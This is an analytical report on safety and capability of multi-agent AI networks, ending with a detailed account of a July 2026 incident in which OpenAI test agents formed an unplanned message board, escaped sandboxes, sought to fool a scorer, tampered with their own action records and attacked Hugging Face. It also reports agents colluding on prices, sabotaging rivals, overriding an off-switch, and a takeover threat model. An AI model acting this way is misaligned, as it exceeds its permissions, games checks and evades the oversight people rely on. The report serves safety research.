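A third project did measure the benefit of working in parallel. 韩 (2026), in the *China Science Daily* article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a Tsinghua University system that had checked four theorems from the same classification by August 2026. The system runs independent tasks at the same time but makes changes that could affect the whole project one by one. This made it 4.2 times faster than running without parallel tasks.

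Speed is not a joint gain in the strict sense, because the same work done in sequence would produce the same proof. But it matters whenever there is a deadline. An attacker who finds a software flaw in a day can use it before the owner fixes it, while one who needs two years probably can't.

### The shortage of multimodal tests

None of these comparisons tests a group that combines models for text, images, sound and robot movement. Tran and Kiela say vision is outside the scope of their work. Kim and colleagues list robot control and medical triage among the settings that still need testing. Systems such as HuggingGPT showed that connected models could turn a picture into speech, but not that they would beat a single multimodal model with the same budget.

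Researchers could use the faulty pump case as a test. They could give the photograph and the recording to one multimodal model and to a network of specialists, with the same budget for each, and then repeat the test with each file available only to its owner's model. The first comparison would show whether specialists are worth connecting, and the second would show how well a network pools information that its members cannot share directly.

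The results from text do not clearly predict whether joining multimodal models would add capability. The experiment with three specialists suggests that sending each file to the right model would help, but the tests with scattered facts suggest that the models might still fail to mention the detail that matters.

### Which tasks show a joint gain

At equal budgets, financial analysis is the only task in these comparisons that showed a large gain from agents working together. It divides into parts that agents can do separately, but so does web research, which gained only 3 points. One reason may be that agents can check each other's results more easily in financial analysis, where many results are numbers. Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents checked each other's work reduced factual errors by 31.4% in that task. Information on the web is more ambiguous, and the agents' messages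 contained less that others could verify.

The mathematical projects also depend on checking, so groups probably help most when a task divides easily and each part is easy to check. Finding security flaws is such a task, because an agent can often test whether a flaw is real. Groups may therefore become useful for cyberattacks sooner than for work whose quality is harder to judge, such as designing a game.

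Routing between specialists brings a smaller gain, as does dividing up the work when the material is badly corrupted. Groups of agents do no better than a single agent, and often do worse, when each step depends on the previous one or when the single agent already does the task well.

The sceptics are probably right about most groups of model copies with the same information. Their argument is much weaker for models that hold different data, provided the models share information from that data.

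## Do safe models make a safe network?

Joining models could make them behave worse even where it adds little capability. Tests of single models are evidence of a network's safety only if safety composes, meaning that a group is safe whenever all its members are. Some properties compose. For example, if no agent can reach the internet, and nothing else links the network to it, the network cannot reach it either. It is less clear whether obeying the law or accepting correction composes. The evidence comes mostly from copies of one model working in text or code under one owner, along with a few simulations of agents that exchange images.

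### How composition fails

Suppose a company lets agent A add suppliers to its payment list and lets agent B pay any supplier on the list. Neither agent alone can send money to an invented supplier, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces such cases to two abilities, a and b, and a forbidden result f that requires both. If cl(X) is everything that agents with the abilities X can eventually do, then

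cl({a}) = {a} and cl({b}) = {b}, but cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

Better tests of A and B would not help, because neither agent has a fault to find. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this pattern for decades. Abilities also combine often in ordinary work. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one ability at once, though most of those combinations are presumably harmless.

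In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that people can divide harmful work among models that each look safe.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a network can behave well even when its parts behave badly. For example, a group of Drexler's independent critics can catch deceptive answers that most of its members miss.

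### Shared flaws

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents instead share a flaw that the same situation triggers in all of them, no agent fails on 99% of days, and all 100 fail at once on the other 1%.

| Chance per day | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
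|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fails | 63% | 1% |
| At least ten fail | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| All 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

On average, one agent fails per day in both cases, so testing a single agent cannot distinguish between them. If one leaked password is enough to cause a disaster, the shared flaw is the better case. But engineers usually protect a network with spare agents and cross-checks, which work well against scattered failures but do nothing when every agent fails at once.

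Copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents in one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments started building a game, 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to create impressive things, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

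A choice that is reasonable for one agent can do serious damage when every agent makes it. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But different agents may still use the same codebase or popular website, and Anderson warns that something in one of these could make many agents misbehave at once. Anderson also recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they check, ideally one from another family.

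### Harm without a faulty agent

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. Customers in this kind of game buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

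Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. If rivals match every price cut at once, a seller that cuts its price loses income and gains no customers. But matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements, because strong competition also pushes sellers towards one price. The way to distinguish the two is to measure how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

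Each agent did what its owner asked, but customers would have been harmed. A test with a single seller could not have detected the problem.

Anthropic also gave agents incompatible tasks. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model. Every model it tested quickly treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

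In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

This is good evidence that newer models can settle conflicts that older ones made worse, but two details make it less reassuring. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before negotiating, and a more capable agent can do more damage before it stops. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best and the losers abandoned their tasks, which means the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to ignore.

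### Organisations that act worse than a single agent

The agents in the pricing game belonged to rivals. Agents on a team with a common goal might instead correct each other. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by comparing teams of agents to a single agent that used the same model.

In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy answered a client's question, such as how to raise a regional bank's profits. Each was based on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company, so each task had a tempting but allegedly unlawful answer. Team members had roles such as research director or cost specialist and communicated by email. In the other two tasks, teams wrote software. One program had to recommend news from a collection in which fake stories attracted more views, and the other had to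 decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

A grading model scored the consultancy's proposals against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source gave those from single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and those from teams 0.38.

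The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager divided the task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm.

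The groups in Anthropic's test with scattered facts failed in a similar way. An ethical objection also comes from only a few members and can be lost before the final answer.

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures, and the structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more. This table gives how far teams fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

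| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared on two kinds of task. On news recommendation, both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the team's instructions, such as the format for emails.

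Teams are therefore not always less ethical than single agents. But a developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted which tasks would show a difference between the two.

### Accepting correction alone and in a group

An agent is corrigible if it lets people stop or change it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can resist correction even if each agent is corrigible on its own.

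They start from a game with one agent and one person. The agent can act immediately and override its off-switch, wait for the person to decide, or switch itself off. It counts as corrigible if waiting is worth at least as much to it as the alternatives:

u(wait) ≥ max{u(act), u(off)}

An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person can block a harmful action. The reason is weaker if the person often makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's estimate of the benefit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how erratic the person is. The agent then waits if

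|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits if the expected benefit is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without permission if the expected benefit is above that range and switches itself off if the expected benefit is below it.

Now suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. Each would wait if the other had switched off, because 0.48 is inside the range. If both campaigns run, however, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. In each cell below, the first number is what agent 1 expects and the second is what agent 2 expects:

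| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could get 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can then gain by changing its choice, so both override the manager, even though both expect a worse result than if they had both waited. Waiting is unattractive because the manager might run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money.

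What matters is how much difference an agent's action makes, given what the other agent does. If agent 2 acts, adding agent 1's campaign changes the result by

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of the difference is 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The expected difference of 0.384 is well above that limit.

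If the combined value of the two campaigns were the sum of their separate values, the difference would be u₁ whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility composes in that case, for any number of agents. But the result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. For example, a bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns would raise an expected benefit of 0.4 to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

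The proof applies to idealised agents that calculate expected value, have fixed beliefs and cannot talk to each other. It does not cover a model trained to accept shutdown whatever the consequences, and the problem disappears if agents have no way to override the switch. The game also has only one overseer. A federated network would have several, which Agrawal and colleagues expect to make the problem harder.

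### Agreement without instructions

A group can also act differently than its members would alone because they follow the majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* that tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw a list of all the others' choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for it. Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

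An earlier version of the study, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gives a formula for the chance that an agent picks option A:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is A's lead as a share of the group, tanh is a standard S-shaped function, and β is now the "majority force", which measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 of 100 agents favour A, then m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent picks A about 60% of the time, so the lead does not grow. With β = 3, it picks A about 77% of the time, so the lead keeps growing.

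Agents running on most models follow the majority less strongly as the group gets bigger, which limits how many can reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group size tested. These models are old, and the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so current models could probably reach it with more than 1,000 agents.

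De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place" for coordination, but that the study does not show agents working together on complex tasks. Agreeing on an arbitrary option is not dangerous, but the same tendency to agree could override a preference that the model was trained to have for good reason.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added the model's own preference, h, to the formula:

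P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

If β = 3 and agents mildly prefer A (h = 0.2), the next agent in an evenly divided group picks A 77% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if 45 of 50 agents already support B, m is −0.8 and the next agent picks A less than 3% of the time. The group stays with B, which its members would not have chosen from an even start. With a stronger preference (h = 0.7), the chance of picking A would be 35%, higher than A's current share of 10%, so the group would recover.

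Real models behaved in both ways. Groups of Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and ChatGPT groups on 30%. But on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy, no matter how few agents supported it at the start.

Outsiders can also push a group into the wrong state. The researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, then removed them. On one contested political question, the group kept its new opinion afterwards. On energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

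The paper describes such attackers as "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 is a lot to add to a group of 50. "Misaligned" here covers any opinion that goes against the group's usual choice, even a harmless one. The agents had no memory, evidence or task, any of which might help them resist the majority. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a similar result with choices between words. In groups of 24, interaction strengthened the agents' initial preference with some models and reversed it with others.

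### Harmful ideas that spread

An idea can also spread from one agent because each agent that adopts it passes it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of six coding agents, one of which had instructions to spread a belief. Some beliefs were benign, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. To find versions that spread well, the researchers had a model rewrite the instructions over several generations.

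The benign beliefs spread more easily. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned its coding work to plan a whale preservation project. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Agents that adopted it often changed files to make the belief persist, but seriously harmful actions were rare. When the first agent could message only one teammate, the belief usually spread no further.

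A second experiment imitated a large, loose network. Agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. If an agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, the idea keeps spreading when agents meet more than 1/p others. The researchers spread instructions to do things such as post an advertisement or delete files. Agents that had saved the instructions in the file that sets their standing goals passed them on 55% of the time, so about two meetings each would be enough to keep the instructions spreading. Agents that had saved them elsewhere passed them on 17% of the time and would need about six meetings each.

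A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had developed to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded the other agent to delete the instructions. Having a task also slowed the spread, mostly by distracting agents from passing the idea on. On a simulated social network, the researchers' usual methods failed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Anderson suggests that the experiments may not capture the ideas most likely to spread in practice, because realistic ones are hard to simulate. Newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.4 resisted belief in AI supremacy, but in the second experiment it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

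Behaviour can also worsen without anyone planting an idea. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary settings became more antisocial over repeated three-player games that rewarded exploiting others. Repeating their original instructions often increased this shift, while reinforcing traits the model already had reduced it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a more natural setting. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break a handful of agents that had email, a chat server and control of their own computers. Unsafe practices passed from one agent to another, but in one case agents also shared caution by coordinating over suspicious requests.

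The clearest multimodal evidence comes from *Agent Smith* (2024), which describes simulations of up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs and shared images from memory. One specially altered image in one agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them behave harmfully, and the number affected grew exponentially.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) model this as an epidemic in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. In each round, half the agents send a question with an image, and the other half answer. An infected agent can therefore pass the image on in only about half of its rounds. The infection grows if the chance of passing it on is more than twice the chance of recovering. With an 80% chance of passing it on and a 10% chance of recovery, the number of infected agents at first grows by about 30% per round. If the chance of recovery were 50%, the number would shrink by about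 10% per round.

Their defence has each agent simulate its future conversations. If an agent would keep choosing the same picture and giving similar harmful replies, the system finds and deletes that picture. This cut the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%.

These attacks also depend on a shared flaw in how the agents process the altered image. A federated network whose members process images differently might stop such an attack sooner than a million copies of one model would.

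## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Researchers had set up most of the groups in these experiments, but in July 2026 a large group of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they took a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking a target without authorisation.

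### Notes between agents, May to early July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from a shared internal store. They could also write to this store, so they were linked in the sense that Reid and colleagues use, although nobody had intended it.

Faulty training tasks led to the first notes. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. While looking for a workaround, it happened to write a file to the store. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.

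By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating through the store, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

On July 4, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The staff rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the breach had not known that a message board existed or understood why communication between the agents mattered.

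### The attack and its discovery

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board.

That board began on July 8, when one of tens of thousands of agents concluded that its task was impossible. It could still create folders in the rebuilt store, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

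The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they got the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, which included tampering with records of their own actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

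On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running for unknown reasons. By July 13, agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents that day.

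Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. That activity set off an alert on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It announced the link on July 21.

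In August, Fortune (2026) reported on the earlier notes after OpenAI executives described them at a security conference. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour.

### How the agents pooled their work

Most of the agents' messages shared information or ideas. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,400 of these, along with 19,300 requests, 6,700 reports of results and 3,800 messages that coordinated work. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files. Once one agent posted a working login or tool, others could use it without repeating the search.

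Agents also divided up the work. Some searched for logins, others studied the scorer, and others maintained shared tools. They developed rules, such as posting "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone. When a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not reply, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The responsible agent later thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead.

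The agent that started the board had a limited computing budget. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. It influenced the group but did not control it, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

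Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the scorer marks that answer. Several agents left behind small programs to report the scoring process to the board. A faulty program could ruin the agent's own result, and a working one would help only the other agents. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little budget left. A dozen or more agents offered to help one volunteer, whose program revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

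Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents "sacrificed their own", but many of the agents that made these sacrifices seemed to think they had little to lose. Some volunteers had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

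Self-interest also seems to explain why most agents joined the attack. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer, while 21 were interested in helping other agents or the group. An agent could have both motives.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These cases resemble the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, although the agents also had a practical reason to join.

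The agents also sometimes restrained each other. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, the group extracted information about the scorer and built tools that many agents used to reach the internet. The investigators would need further experiments to know how hard these milestones were to reach, and they could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. During the period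 they studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

The experiments with the scorer are the clearest example of agents gaining from cooperation. An agent working alone could not have learned anything from them, whatever its budget, because its run ended before the results came in.

The gain from sharing discoveries is harder to separate from the gain from extra computing. Suppose an attack needs two independent discoveries, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of making each one during its run:

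| Arrangement | Chance of having both discoveries |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0004% |
| 500 agents that share nothing | 0.2% |
| 500 agents that share every discovery | 40% |
| One agent with 500 times the budget, which keeps its notes | 40%, but it takes 500 times as long |

Sharing makes success 200 times as likely for the same 500 agents, even if they are all copies of one model. But a single agent with the same total budget would eventually do equally well, so the gain is in speed and is not a joint gain in the strict sense. OpenAI says that pooling work and computing took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pooling work from the effect of pooling computing.

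Sharing information also spread a mistake among the agents, who told one another about a check that did not exist. Hundreds of them worked to defeat it. An agent that had ignored the advice on the board and simply submitted the flag would have passed its task.

### Why the group formed, and how OpenAI responded

The agents had strong reasons to look for help. Many had impossible tasks, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they used more reasoning.

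The agents' training probably mattered too. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Willison, who summarised OpenAI's conference talk, says the model's training began on June 11, when the first message board already existed. OpenAI's models also learn to delegate tasks to subagents through an official tool. The company believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels and that training then reinforced it.

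One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain why agents followed orders from strangers, but they did not investigate this. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended weakness.

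The group was therefore unplanned, but OpenAI had taught its members to cooperate, so the incident is weaker evidence that any large set of agents will organise itself. This is only slightly reassuring, because other developers also want agents that work well in groups.

OpenAI had also turned off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, and its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. In later experiments, the safeguards used on customers' models made attacks on outside systems less likely, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI itself, which by then knew what to look for.

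Within days of the discovery, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause covered some of the company's training. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

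Hugging Face's chief executive believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the chief executive nevertheless called for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

### Does it apply to federated multimodal networks?

The incident involved text and code on one company's systems. Apart from those running on the research model, nearly all the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The agents had similar training and the same kind of task, and they could all use the same store. Agents from different firms might have less reason to trust each other.

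A federated network would make pooling easier in one respect, though, because agent protocols provide a channel and rules for using it. OpenAI's agents had to discover a channel and invent the rules themselves.

There is also slight evidence that pooled work can pass from one model to another. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. These agents also belonged to OpenAI, but they had not taken part in the earlier work. Stopping every member of a group may therefore not be enough if the group's files remain.

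### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could study, and almost all their evidence came from July 7 to 13. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions.

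On their second visit, the investigators had records covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents' records, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some editing decisions.

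A more serious problem is that the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The investigators also could not rule out that it had lied.

The counts of message types are fairly reliable because they come from simple text searches. The figure of 700 attackers and many of the stories about sacrifice and persuasion depend on the model's classifications. People checked only some of these by hand.

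This evidence became public partly by luck. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked another company. The technology newsletter Platformer says OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

### A warning or an ordinary accident?

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, found the incident far more severe than expected. It felt to Cotra more than halfway from the cases of AI cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running at an AI developer. These agents could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as the company handed more work to AI.

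"More than halfway" to a takeover is an impression, since nobody can measure that distance. The July agents also had no plan to take over. They tried to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have tried to deceive people if that had been their focus.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems may coordinate both better and faster than people. The agents built a working organisation in about three days, which is strong evidence that they coordinate faster. The evidence that they coordinate better is mixed, since they also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and pursued a goal that was pointless from the start.

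The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives a calmer reading. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. The commentary appeared nine days before the two main reports, so it could not consider their account of how the group was organised.

Rao describes the dispute as one between people who see an early machine civilisation and security sceptics who see poor sandboxing, exposed passwords and an irresponsible test. The sceptics explain well how the agents met and broke out, but poor sandboxing does not explain why agents with separate tasks divided up the work and took risks for each other.

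OpenAI has removed the shared store from its research sandboxes, and the two sides would also expect different results from this repair. If weak isolation was the main problem, the removal should largely prevent new groups from forming. But if the models now tend to seek each other out, they will look for another channel, as they did within about three days of the first board's removal.

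## Can anyone measure and monitor what a network can do?

Before the July 2026 attack, OpenAI staff saw several signs that agents were exchanging messages, but did not realise what the group could do. To prevent a repeat, a developer would have to measure a group's capability in advance and notice when agents form an unplanned group. Both are difficult even for a company that owns every agent. In a federated network, perhaps nobody has enough access to do either.

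### What system cards test

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company's assessment of catastrophic risk begins with individual models. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and compares the results with thresholds. A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

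Such a test can miss a capability that exists only in combination. Each of the three narrow systems in the chemistry example from Hammond and colleagues might fall far below the threshold. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models at once, but these reports don't cover networks that include other firms' models.

Outside evaluators also tend to study one model at a time. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. That assessment helps Anthropic decide how to handle Mythos 5.2 but gives little idea of what the model could do alongside models from other companies.

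Incidents sometimes change risk assessments. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The Opus 5 card does report tests of groups of agents, but it lists them with the general capability benchmarks, separately from its chapters on weapons and cyberattacks. All the agents were copies of Opus 5. In one design, five or ten agents saw the whole task and could message each other, with one of them as lead. In the other, a lead agent could create any number of subagents, which saw only the lead's instructions.

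On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Each team member could use up to a million tokens, and Anthropic also ran a single agent with an allowance of ten million, so the total allowances were equal. This makes the result a much better estimate of the gain from combining agents than the 90.2% improvement Anthropic reported for its research system in 2025. The estimate is still imperfect because costs rose with the number of agents and the team may have used more of its allowance.

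The single agent failed on about 9.5% of questions, so the team's 3.1-point gain eliminated roughly a third of the failures. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with ten million tokens. A five-agent team was 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team to ten agents saved very little time.

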